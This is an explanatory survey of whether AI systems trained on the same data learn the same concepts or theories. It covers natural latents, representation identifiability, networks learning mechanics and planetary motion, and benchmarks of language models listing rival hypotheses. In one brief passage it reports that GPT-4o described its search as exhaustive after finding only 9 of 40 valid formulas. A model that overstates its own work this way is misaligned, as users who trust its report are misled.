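Even much less noise rules out an exact natural latent. If the second light copied the first 99 percent of the time and took a random setting the other 1 percent, the two would share 0.955 bits of information but still have no exact natural latent. Any useful theory of shared concepts therefore has to be approximate.

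The hidden switch and the coin's bias are not functions of anything Alice and Bob can observe, unlike Carol's majority. In 2026 Lorell proved that if any latent nearly meets the conditions, some function of the observations nearly meets them too. The computer-checked proof, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, replaces a 2025 proof that turned out to be invalid. It shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and later work cut this to 96. With the lower factor, a total error of a thousandth of a bit becomes at most about a tenth of a bit, which is a useful limit. But the exact bias of Carol's coin has a total error of about one bit, and the resulting limit of about 96 bits is too loose to be informative because the batches share only 3.9 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

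### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers the temperature of a gas, which is approximately a natural latent because separate regions of the gas all reveal it and are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The velocity of Lorentz's ether is not a natural latent, because neither half of the evidence reveals it, and it has no counterpart in Einstein's theory. Followers of Lorentz and Einstein could therefore agree about temperature and still disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

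The theorem also puts no limit on how complicated a translation can be. If Bob stores the result of the witnesses' coin toss in a fixed code, the coded result is still a natural latent, and a function still connects it to Alice's latent. So the theorem doesn't rule out translations too long to use, which Yudkowsky worries about.

Predictions that are close by the usual measure don't guarantee shared concepts either. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, imagine a line carrying a million random bits. Alice is almost sure the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure the line is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^(−50). Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common for a latent to explain.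 Yet their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average evidence an observation would provide for the right model over the wrong one.

Some readers replied that Alice and Bob ought to use different concepts because their expectations differ so much. That seems right, and a single message would settle their disagreement, because a million matching bits would easily overcome odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1. The example shows that nearly equal predictions do not in general guarantee shared concepts, but the gap it describes is temporary.

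### When data fix a network's representation

Machine learning researchers study a related question under the name *identifiability*. A model's latents are identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine them up to some simple transformation, such as a rotation. A network's *representation* is the list of numbers it computes from an input before producing its answer. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) treats a predictor as a representation followed by a *head* that turns it into an answer. Doubling every number in the representation and having the head halve them leaves the answers unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine the representation completely.

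Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied programs that try to find the separate factors behind unlabelled images, such as an object's size and colour. Suppose size s and colour c are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred at zero. Then (s + c)/√2 and (s − c)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A model built on these mixtures can generate exactly the same images as one built on size and colour, so no number of images can show which pair is real. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many alternative sets of factors, each mixing all the original ones, fit the data equally well.

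They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. Settings and random starting points affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They concluded that the task requires inductive biases that suit the data, not that it is hopeless. The result rules out a guarantee that each concept in one model matches a single concept in the other, but translation is still possible, since anyone who knows both mixtures can recover size and colour.

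Stronger guarantees hold for models that give each possible answer y a score f(x)·g(y) and turn the scores into probabilities, as many language models do in their last layer. Here f(x) is the representation of the input x, and g(y) is a list of numbers for the answer y. The difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so two models that agree on every probability also agree on all these differences. This gives a set of linear equations connecting the two models' representations. With enough sufficiently varied answers, the equations have a unique solution, so one representation is a fixed linear transformation of the other. GPT-2 easily meets this condition because it has about 50,000 possible answers and its representations contain only around a thousand numbers.

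Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can make nearly the same predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, without having similar representations. When both models are almost certain of the right answer, the tiny probabilities they give to the wrong ones reflect how each arranges its concepts, but barely affect the divergence. The researchers also found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, classified about equally well but had quite different representations. They then defined another measure of distance, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and proved that models close by this measure do have similar representations.

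Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish agreement between training runs from correctness. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation, and *structurally* identifiable if it matches the factors that produced the data. They proved that representations in a network's middle layers are nearly statistically identifiable, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, if training succeeds perfectly and the later layers barely change distances.

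That last condition excludes the network that counts all the ones in a string before checking whether the total is odd. Its later layers must give the same answer for counts of 2 and 4 but different answers for counts of 2 and 3, so they can't preserve distances. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that this network shares a representation with the one that tracks only whether the count is odd or even. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is difficult to test directly, though common training techniques push networks toward it.

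To get from agreement to correctness, they have to assume that the real process that turns hidden factors into data also roughly preserves distances. Independent component analysis, a standard method, can then find the rotation that separates the factors, unless those factors follow bell curves, as size and colour did above. On microscope images of cells, this helped separate biological differences from differences between laboratory batches. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that models trained to predict their own next internal state can recover the true hidden factors under a different assumption, that the prediction errors have a particular shape, such as a bell curve.

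### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis object that shared concepts come from similarities between observers. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Two systems with the same camera can also form different concepts if they have different goals. For example, one program might score points for making the top half of a six-by-six grid black and the bottom half white, while another scores points for a white border around a black centre. If both have too little memory to list every square separately, the first has a use for "top half" and the second for "border", and neither needs the other's concept.

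Defenders reply that the hypothesis compares systems with access to the same information, and that weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. If the two programs had to share one grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do next. Critics answer that if the hypothesis requires similar senses, goals and memory limits, it is close to the claim that identical systems think alike. A possible compromise is to show that small differences between systems produce only small differences in their concepts, but this requires a way to measure both kinds of difference.

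The objection also applies to the theorem about natural latents, which assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts. Wentworth reasonably defends this assumption for physical objects on the grounds that things interact mainly with their neighbours. Dividing space into local regions therefore suits almost any observer, and nobody gains by treating five scattered patches of space as one thing. It is much less clear what the two parts should be for "harm" or "easy to understand".

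A natural latent is also efficient to store, because it is the smallest latent that explains what two parts of the world share. A system with limited memory therefore benefits from using it. But no theorem shows how many of the concepts people care about are natural latents, or how often trained networks meet the conditions closely enough for a translation to be useful. Researchers have to examine particular systems to find out.

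## Experiments on whether networks trained on the same data learn the same theory

The easiest systems to examine are small networks trained on well-understood physics. Researchers can use a known law to generate data, train many networks on that data, and check whether the networks have learned the law or something else that fits.

### A thousand networks learning mechanics

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks that could use either of two standard forms of classical mechanics. The Hamiltonian form derives a system's motion from its total energy, kinetic plus potential, and the Lagrangian form derives it from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

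Take a weight on a spring, with position x and velocity y, in units that make its acceleration −x. Its kinetic energy is ½y² and its potential energy is ½x². Let S stand for the function that a theory uses, and let subscripts mark its derivatives, so that S_x is the rate at which S changes with x. The two forms then give the acceleration as:

Hamiltonian: −S_x, with S = ½y² + ½x²

Lagrangian: (S_x − S_xy·y)/S_yy, with S = ½y² − ½x²

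Both work out to −x. Physicists usually regard the two forms as versions of one theory, because for ordinary mechanical systems each can be translated into the other. If two networks differed only in this way, their theories would be much closer to each other than Lorentz's and Einstein's were.

Each network computes a function S from position and velocity. It then predicts the acceleration as a sum of 172 terms, calculated from x, y and the derivatives of S and multiplied by adjustable weights. S can differ from one physical system to another, but each network uses the same weights for all of them, so a single formula has to work for every system. The 172 terms include the ingredients of both textbook forms and many combinations that no textbook uses. The networks differed only in their random starting values, or "seeds".

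On the spring alone, one network spread nearly all its weight over 42 terms, although a single term would have been enough. Most of the 42 were redundant. When S contains only squares and products of x and y, its second derivatives are constants, so many different terms reduce to multiples of x.

Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, gravity in one dimension, a spring so fast that relativity matters, and two invented systems. They introduced one every 10,000 training steps and repeated the experiment with up to 1,000 seeds. Some networks that had fitted the earlier systems failed on the next one, and some that had failed recovered when trained on a harder one. The average number of important terms fell as they added systems. In one network, the number used for the spring fell from 20 to 6. Longer training may explain part of this decline, since each new system added 10,000 steps under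 a penalty for using many terms. Networks trained on the harder systems first ended up relying on different terms.

The researchers classified each network by whether its S combined kinetic and potential energy with the same sign, as the Hamiltonian does, or with opposite signs, as the Lagrangian does. After training on only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 percent of the networks had a Hamiltonian-like S. From the gravity problem onward, most had a Lagrangian-like one.

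They also tested how well each textbook formula could account for a network's own terms, using R², the share of the variation that a fit explains (1 is perfect). On the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the Lagrangian formula scored 0.97 and the Hamiltonian formula 0.73. On the fast spring, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.9999 and 0.9995.

The 90 percent agreement on the simple systems came from an inductive bias the networks shared, not from the data. For the spring, S = ½x² + ½cy² gives the right acceleration through −S_x whatever the value of c. A positive c makes S Hamiltonian-like and a negative c makes it Lagrangian-like, and measurements of the spring can't show which is right.

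The later switch to the Lagrangian is less impressive than it looks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Hamilton's equations require momentum, but the networks received velocity. In a double pendulum, the momentum that goes with each angle depends on both angles and both speeds, so the true Hamiltonian gives wrong answers when a network uses velocity in place of momentum. The choice of coordinates doesn't fully explain the switch, because it began with the gravity problem, where the moving object has a mass of 1 and its momentum equals its velocity. But a fairer comparison would let the networks learn their own coordinates, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

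The architecture also limited which theories the networks could learn. Every network had to learn a single function and differentiate it, an idea that the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian forms share. Fu and colleagues found no third description of mechanics among their 172 terms, but this design ruled out any theory that didn't rely on such a function.

Their most direct evidence of agreement has another weakness. For each of 50 networks, they found the main pattern of variation among its terms, and these patterns were strongly correlated across networks. On the simple systems, though, the main pattern mostly matched the true acceleration. A network's terms add up to its predicted acceleration, so any two networks that predict well share at least that much. On the harder systems, the pattern did not always match the acceleration, and the researchers left open what it represented.

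Even when engineers build the Lagrangian formula into a network, the data do not determine which Lagrangian it learns. Many Lagrangians describe a double pendulum, and some differ by more than a scaling factor. *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its network nevertheless learned the textbook one, up to a scaling factor. The others would have fitted the motion equally well, so inductive bias must have determined which one the network learned here too.

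### Good forecasts without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the theory behind its data. Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a trained network learns something new from a few examples.

Suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and can step left, step right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at the second position. The researchers invent a task by randomly assigning "yes" or "no" to each position, then train a copy of the network on a small number of labelled sequences. If the network keeps track of the walker's position, it should give the same answer to both sequences. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different answers. The researchers repeat this with 100 invented tasks and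 compute two scores, one for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and one for telling apart sequences that end at different positions. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess.

A transformer trained to continue the walker's sequences always chose a legal move but scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An older design called an LSTM, trained on the same sequences, scored 0.78 and 0.92. So two networks can be equally good at the original task and still generalize differently from it.

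For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

The network did badly on the probe. The invented tasks this time were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the only quantities Newton's theory needs. After learning one of these tasks, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

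The researchers also trained it to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that looks up the most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

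The researchers gave the network two labelled forces from each solar system on which they tested it. It needed these because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Two labelled forces are enough to set the scale. The researchers also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its implied law was no better, with a force proportional to m₁ times e^(−r).

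The probe can show that a network doesn't generalize according to a particular theory, but researchers have to guess what it uses instead. For a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues had a good guess, which was that it tends to treat boards with the same legal moves as equivalent. Such boards are interchangeable if the only task is to name a legal move. The transformer almost always chose legal moves, but it was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63).

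The network had still learned something useful about the board. After further training to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a network that had not first been trained on game records. A network that does badly on the probe may therefore still have learned much of the game's structure.

### Ellipses or forces

Vafa and colleagues showed that their planetary network did not generalize like Newton's theory. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why and found three inductive biases that together led a transformer to represent forces.

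The first was spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code with random starting values, so the codes of neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those of distant ones until training connected them. Liu and colleagues could recover a bin's true position from its code in the trained network with an R² of only 0.86, and points from a circular orbit fell into four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map has trouble calculating the distances it needs to apply an inverse-square law.

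Small experiments on waves showed how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the amount of data, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the map's error about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. The improvement slows down with very large amounts of data. Using the coordinates themselves as numbers, instead of bins, avoids the problem.

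The second bias, stability, addressed a different problem, which plain numbers caused. Each forecast became part of the input for the next, so small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew away. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers made better forecasts than those that used bins, whatever amount of data was tested.

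With these two changes, the network produced accurate orbits but did not represent force precisely. A precise representation required the third bias, temporal locality, which limits how many past positions the network can use. The researchers compared networks that could use the last 100 positions with networks that could use only the last two, and measured how well various quantities could be read from the networks' internal activity.

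| Quantity read from the network | Last 100 positions | Last 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, because Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

Both methods work because a planet that orbits a single star under an inverse-square force follows an ellipse. Suppose a planet moves around a circle of radius 1 at one radian per unit of time, and we record its position every 0.2 units. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). The Keplerian method finds the circle and continues another 0.2 radians along it, to (0.9801, 0.1987). The Newtonian method doubles the current position, subtracts the previous one, and adds the acceleration times the square of the time step. The acceleration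 is 1 toward the star, so the result is (2 − 0.9801 − 0.04, 0.1987), or (0.9799, 0.1987). The small difference comes from the finite time step.

Orbits like these can't show which method a network uses. If the star's mass suddenly doubled, someone using Newton's method could double the acceleration and predict a first coordinate of about 0.940, while continuing the old circle would still give 0.980. The tie between the two methods is therefore transient, like the one between the two fruit programs before the price of oranges changed.

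The network with the longer memory made somewhat better long-range forecasts, because fitting a curve to many positions is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their forecasts would therefore have picked the one with the poorer representation of force.

These results depend on reading quantities from a network's activity, but a network can encode a quantity without using it to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues had designed their probe partly to avoid this problem. Two positions are also enough to determine the ellipse if the star's mass is known, as it was in these simulations, where it never changed. The short memory therefore made the Newtonian method easier to learn but did not rule out the other method.

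In his blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique". He suggests that when a network has only one task, many different models may perform equally well. He also says that the network from the earlier study had learned Kepler's laws, which the evidence does not establish. The clearest ellipses appeared in the networks that Liu and colleagues had repaired, while the original network had a poor map of space.

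In its abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, *From Kepler to Newton* overstates the case in another way by calling the correct law "impossible to learn" without such biases. The experiments show only that particular networks failed to learn it from particular data, and more training can sometimes make a large difference. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes networks designed to identify a quantity that stays constant as a system moves. For a pendulum, one of these networks improved from an R² of 0.78 to 0.9998 with more data and longer training.

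### Attempts to add more physics

Later studies confirm that a network can forecast accurately and still get the physics wrong. *Prediction Is Not Physics* also tested networks that generate motion directly. Their paths looked roughly right, but the energy along each path varied thousands of times more than in the true motion.

In November 2026, Christou, Kar and colleagues returned to planets in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, with transformers about the size of the one Vafa and colleagues had used. One version represented each planet's position relative to its star and also learned to predict how its own internal representation would change as the planet moved. After a little training on forces, its predictions of their direction had an average agreement of 0.54 with the true direction, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for a plain transformer. An agreement of 0.54 is an error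 of about 57 degrees, so the network was still far from Newton's law. This comparison used only one seed.

Other results from the same study show why one seed isn't enough. The plain transformer's average forecasting error over three seeds was 1.08, with a standard deviation of 1.64. Training it to calculate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the average error to 0.14. A design that compared bodies in pairs reduced the error further, to 0.06. But the paths from the pairwise design conserved angular momentum less well than those from a similar network with worse forecasts.

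The random seed can even determine whether a network learns anything useful. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) tested networks on grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Each transformer either began using the evidence within the first 18,000 training steps or was still ignoring it after 200,000. At the two largest sizes, one seed in three kept ignoring it, even though the networks had the same design and data.

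### When more tasks bring networks together

Liu's first suggestion for getting networks to learn Newton's laws is to give them more varied tasks. Newton's laws cover both chaotic motion and the orbit of one planet around one star, while an ellipse works only for the orbit.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the effect of training networks on more tasks in a world made of 5,075 real cities. The networks saw only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. The seven kinds of question all depended on the cities' coordinates, which the networks never saw.

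Networks each trained on one kind of question arranged the cities very differently. Those that learned distances formed thread-like structures, for example, while those that learned compass directions formed scattered clusters. Even networks trained on the same kind of question varied considerably with the random seed. When each network learned two or three kinds of question, the arrangements became much more alike, with similarity reaching about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for pairs of networks that had no question in common. Single-question networks also answered their own questions well, so the extra similarity did not come simply from better performance.

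All these networks had the same architecture. A shared map also did not guarantee that they could use it consistently. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it on examples about 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities in other tasks when most of the examples were questions about angles, but only for distance when most were questions about distance. A network that worked everything out from one map should have been able to use the cities in other tasks in both cases.

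Meng, Yang and colleagues found more mixed results in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (October 2026). They trained networks to calculate properties of permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Networks that had learned two mathematically related properties had an average similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for networks that had learned unrelated ones. When each network learned four properties, the average ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 but did not rise steadily with the number of related properties.

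These networks were more alike than the ones that had learned a single property, which fits Park's result, but their similarity was far below 0.85. This is probably because every question about the cities depends on two coordinates for each city, so one map is enough to answer them all. But the number of descents in a permutation and the length of its longest increasing run depend on different features of the list, and no comparably small summary determines every property.

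The variety of the training data can also determine whether a network finds a general rule. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by between 8 and 1,024 different random processes. Each network behaved like one of four simple predictors, some of which relied on memorized processes while others could adapt to new ones. The predictor depended on the variety of the data and the stage of training.

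More varied data therefore rules out theories that worked only on the earlier cases, much as new experiments do for scientists. Which of the remaining theories a network learns depends on its inductive bias, including the coordinates, the length of its memory, the penalty for extra terms and sometimes the random seed.

### What small networks can say about frontier systems

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their force experiment on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that matched them were simpler than those from the planetary network but still wrong.

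The result shows that the models did not reliably recognize when to use Newton's law, although any of them could have stated it if asked. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three companies have since released much stronger models.

Language models also differ from these small networks in that they learn physics from textbooks, so two of them may agree about gravity because people taught them the same theory. Such agreement is weak evidence of what they would do in a field without textbooks. The small networks avoid this problem, but the researchers who built them already knew the answer and could choose the coordinates, terms and memory length with it in mind.

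Inductive bias can also change with model size. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examined whether language models extend newly learned facts to other members of the same category. Given the same amount of new data, models with 70 million and one billion parameters did this best, while larger models did it less. The larger models memorized the new facts faster, which may have reduced the pressure to learn the general pattern. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, saw signs that larger networks agreed more with one another, though all of their networks were tiny. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting what a frontier model will do.

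Frontier systems learn from far more varied data than any of these networks, so fewer theories should fit their data. This helps when two theories predict different things in some new case, as a theory of orbits based on ellipses and one based on forces do. It would not help with a pair like Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, which make the same predictions, and none of these experiments tested a pair of that kind.

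## Tests of whether AI systems can find the rival hypotheses

A network trained to predict orbits needs only one method that works, but scientists who want to know whether the evidence settles a question have to look for other hypotheses that fit it. Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals to their theories. AI systems that propose hypotheses might search more widely than people do, or they might miss the same rivals because they learned from what people wrote.

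### Listing every hypothesis that fits

Researchers can build puzzles to which they know every answer, whereas nobody can count the theories that Darwin missed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on such puzzles. In one, the model gets a top-down view of a three-by-three grid that shows which squares have blocks on them. Blocks can't float, and a stack can be one, two or three blocks high. If the view shows three occupied squares, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit it.

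The researchers asked for as many proposals as there were valid arrangements, and each request included the model's earlier proposals. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the plan, and *uniqueness* is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. *Recovery* is the share of valid arrangements that the model found. A model whose 27 proposals all fit the plan but included nine repeats would score 100 percent for validity and 67 percent for both uniqueness and recovery.

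In another puzzle, the model has to work out which variables influence which others from what changes when someone disturbs each one. In the hardest puzzle, it has to find a logical formula that predicts whether offspring have a trait from whether each parent has it. The table gives each model's recovery and the date of the version tested.

| Model | Blocks, 27 arrangements | Blocks, 125 arrangements | Formulas, hardest level |
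|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.8% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Grok-4 (July 2025) | 99.8% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 95.1% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 48.7% | – | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 85.2% | – | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 6.0% | – | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 14.3% | – | 14.1% |

Recovery fell as the number of valid answers grew. With 125 arrangements, every proposal from the three leading models fit the plan, but many were repeats. The same thing happened on the puzzle about influences when it had 160 valid answers, of which these models found between 58 and 72 percent. A program that picked among 125 arrangements at random and kept no record of its picks would find about 63 percent of them in 125 tries. The leading models did only somewhat better, even though they had a record of theirs. They kept poor track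 of their earlier answers, but this doesn't show that any particular arrangement was beyond their ability.

The formulas provide better evidence of a blind spot. At the hardest level, none of the seven models found any valid formulas with four or five logical operators, although GPT-5 found 68 percent of the simpler ones. Chen and colleagues tried making the choices of three models more random and tripling the number of attempts, but neither reliably helped. Telling the models how many operators to use helped a little. Grok-4 then found 17 percent of the complex formulas and three other models found about 3 percent, though GPT-5 found fewer formulas overall.

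Many of the missing formulas were not meaningful rivals. "Not both parents" and "not the mother or not the father" always give the same answer, but the scoring counts them as two hypotheses. When each of two parents either has or lacks a trait, only 16 different rules are possible, and a single observation leaves eight. In one test, 40 formulas fit a single observation, so most of them must have made the same predictions as another formula on the list. Chen and colleagues treat them as different mechanisms, which they could be in a real cell, but Norton would suspect that many were the same theory in different words.

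In that test, GPT-4o produced nine of the 40 formulas but described its search as exhaustive. Someone who then eliminated eight of the nine and accepted the last would be overlooking the other 31, as the detective forgot the intruder.

The models did better on real data about six yeast genes, where the task was to find every logical rule that explained which combinations of missing genes killed the cell. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found all the rules, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 85.7 percent, and the other three models found none. Since 85.7 percent is six sevenths, there were probably only seven rules to find.

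These results are already old by the standards of AI research, since the newest model tested dates from August 2025. An AI agent that can write and run code could also solve the puzzles by listing every possible hypothesis, but only because the researchers supplied the language for stating them. Nobody could have found general relativity by listing all the formulas in Newton's vocabulary, so even finding every hypothesis in these puzzles would not show that a system can conceive of a theory that requires new concepts.

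### Ideas for real research questions

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for questions to which nobody has a full list of answers. They took the questions and background from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out each paper's own hypotheses. Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and two were agents that search the web. The models came from eight providers and included versions of Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok.

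The researchers sent each author five AI-generated hypotheses about the author's own paper. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Each set covered one hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to adopt it.

In the paper's title, "diverge" means to produce ideas that differ from one another, and "negate" means to propose that an effect or relationship does not exist. Bao and colleagues measured both with software rather than with the scientists' ratings. The chat models' ideas for a given paper were more alike than those of any other group. The reasoning models' ideas covered a wider range and differed from one another, from the chat models' ideas and from the scientists' ideas. The comparison between reasoning models and people was inconclusive, so the title's criticism of reasoning models' ability to diverge is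 too strong.

The result on negation was clearer. Scientists rarely proposed that an effect was absent, but all 26 models did so even less often. This matters for underdetermination because "there is no effect" is a rival to almost any causal explanation. If children who play violent games are more aggressive, one hypothesis worth testing is that the games make no difference. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose such hypotheses because journals rarely publish negative results, which leaves few of those results in the training data.

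The ratings are a poor guide to whether the models found important rival hypotheses, because scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. They considered those ideas more probable but less novel. Darwin, for example, might have given Galton's rival theory of inheritance a low score.

Rating ideas one at a time can also hide how similar they are. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers who work on language rated AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for ideas from human experts. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each look new beside the existing literature and still be variations on a few templates. It also reports that AI ideas rated highly for novelty did not live up to their promise when researchers carried them out.

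### Designs, proofs and theories

Machines have found things that people had missed. The physicist Mario Krenn has spent years writing programs that design experiments. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) reports that these programs found setups that no human physicist could find, including ways to entangle particles of light and designs for very sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories have built many of the experiments. People usually need weeks to understand why a design works, so the programs were not just filling in details of a familiar plan.

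In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls the disproof a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He adds that it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

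A proof shows what follows from accepted axioms, and Krenn's programs use accepted physics to design ways of producing a specified result, so neither a proof nor a design is a rival theory of the same data. Proofs and designs both have a clear test of success. A rival theory must fit the existing evidence, but it must also give a different account of the world and be credible enough to deserve attention, and no program can check those last two requirements as easily.

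In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test, which is to train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. This would show whether a machine can conceive of a theory that most scientists of the time could not.

Early attempts have mostly failed. 张 describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea. Usually it just imitated the language of old physics books. Another team's model, whose training data was supposed to end in 1930, sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s, so later material had probably leaked in.

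These failures are weak evidence about the best current systems. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest historical models, Talkie, which is small by current standards. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text published before 1930. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, so a fair test would need to compare a model's success rate with theirs.

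Some researchers think more than size limits language models. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the models can generalize from data and derive consequences, but can't invent the new premises that a theory like Einstein's requires. He suggests that they lack the physical experience Einstein drew on when he imagined someone in a falling elevator. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, answer that Planck needed no such experience to propose that energy comes in fixed amounts. In their view, the models lack any mechanism that penalizes a wrong assumption enough to force its revision.

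Balani and Panda also describe a reply to Zahavy from another critic, who points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory and special relativity, largely by deduction. This weakens the claim that a particular kind of leap is necessary, because a machine could reach the same theory in a different way. But Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach, which makes a derivation much easier to find.

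### Using machines to search for unconceived alternatives

Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, argue that machine learning could turn Stanford's problem into an advantage for realists. Human habits of thought, they say, limit which possibilities scientists consider. A neural network has different biases, so after learning from the available evidence, it might generate plausible phenomena that nobody had imagined. If scientists took these into account when building a theory, a later rival would be less likely to surprise them.

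Spelda and Stritecky propose using *generative adversarial networks*, in which two networks are trained together. One produces artificial examples, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real data. Training continues until the second network can no longer tell the difference. They hope that the first network's output will include realistic cases from "left out regions" that the original data did not cover.

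However, such a network usually generates phenomena rather than theories. Two networks that fit the same data can generate different phenomena if their inductive biases differ. Neither output is an observation, so it isn't evidence about what will happen, and scientists still have to make the measurement.

The examples from cosmology have a further weakness in their training data. One team trained a network on simulated maps of how matter bends light across the sky, and the network then produced convincing new maps. Because the simulations assumed the standard model of cosmology, the new maps can help physicists see what that model allows but can't reveal a rival to it.

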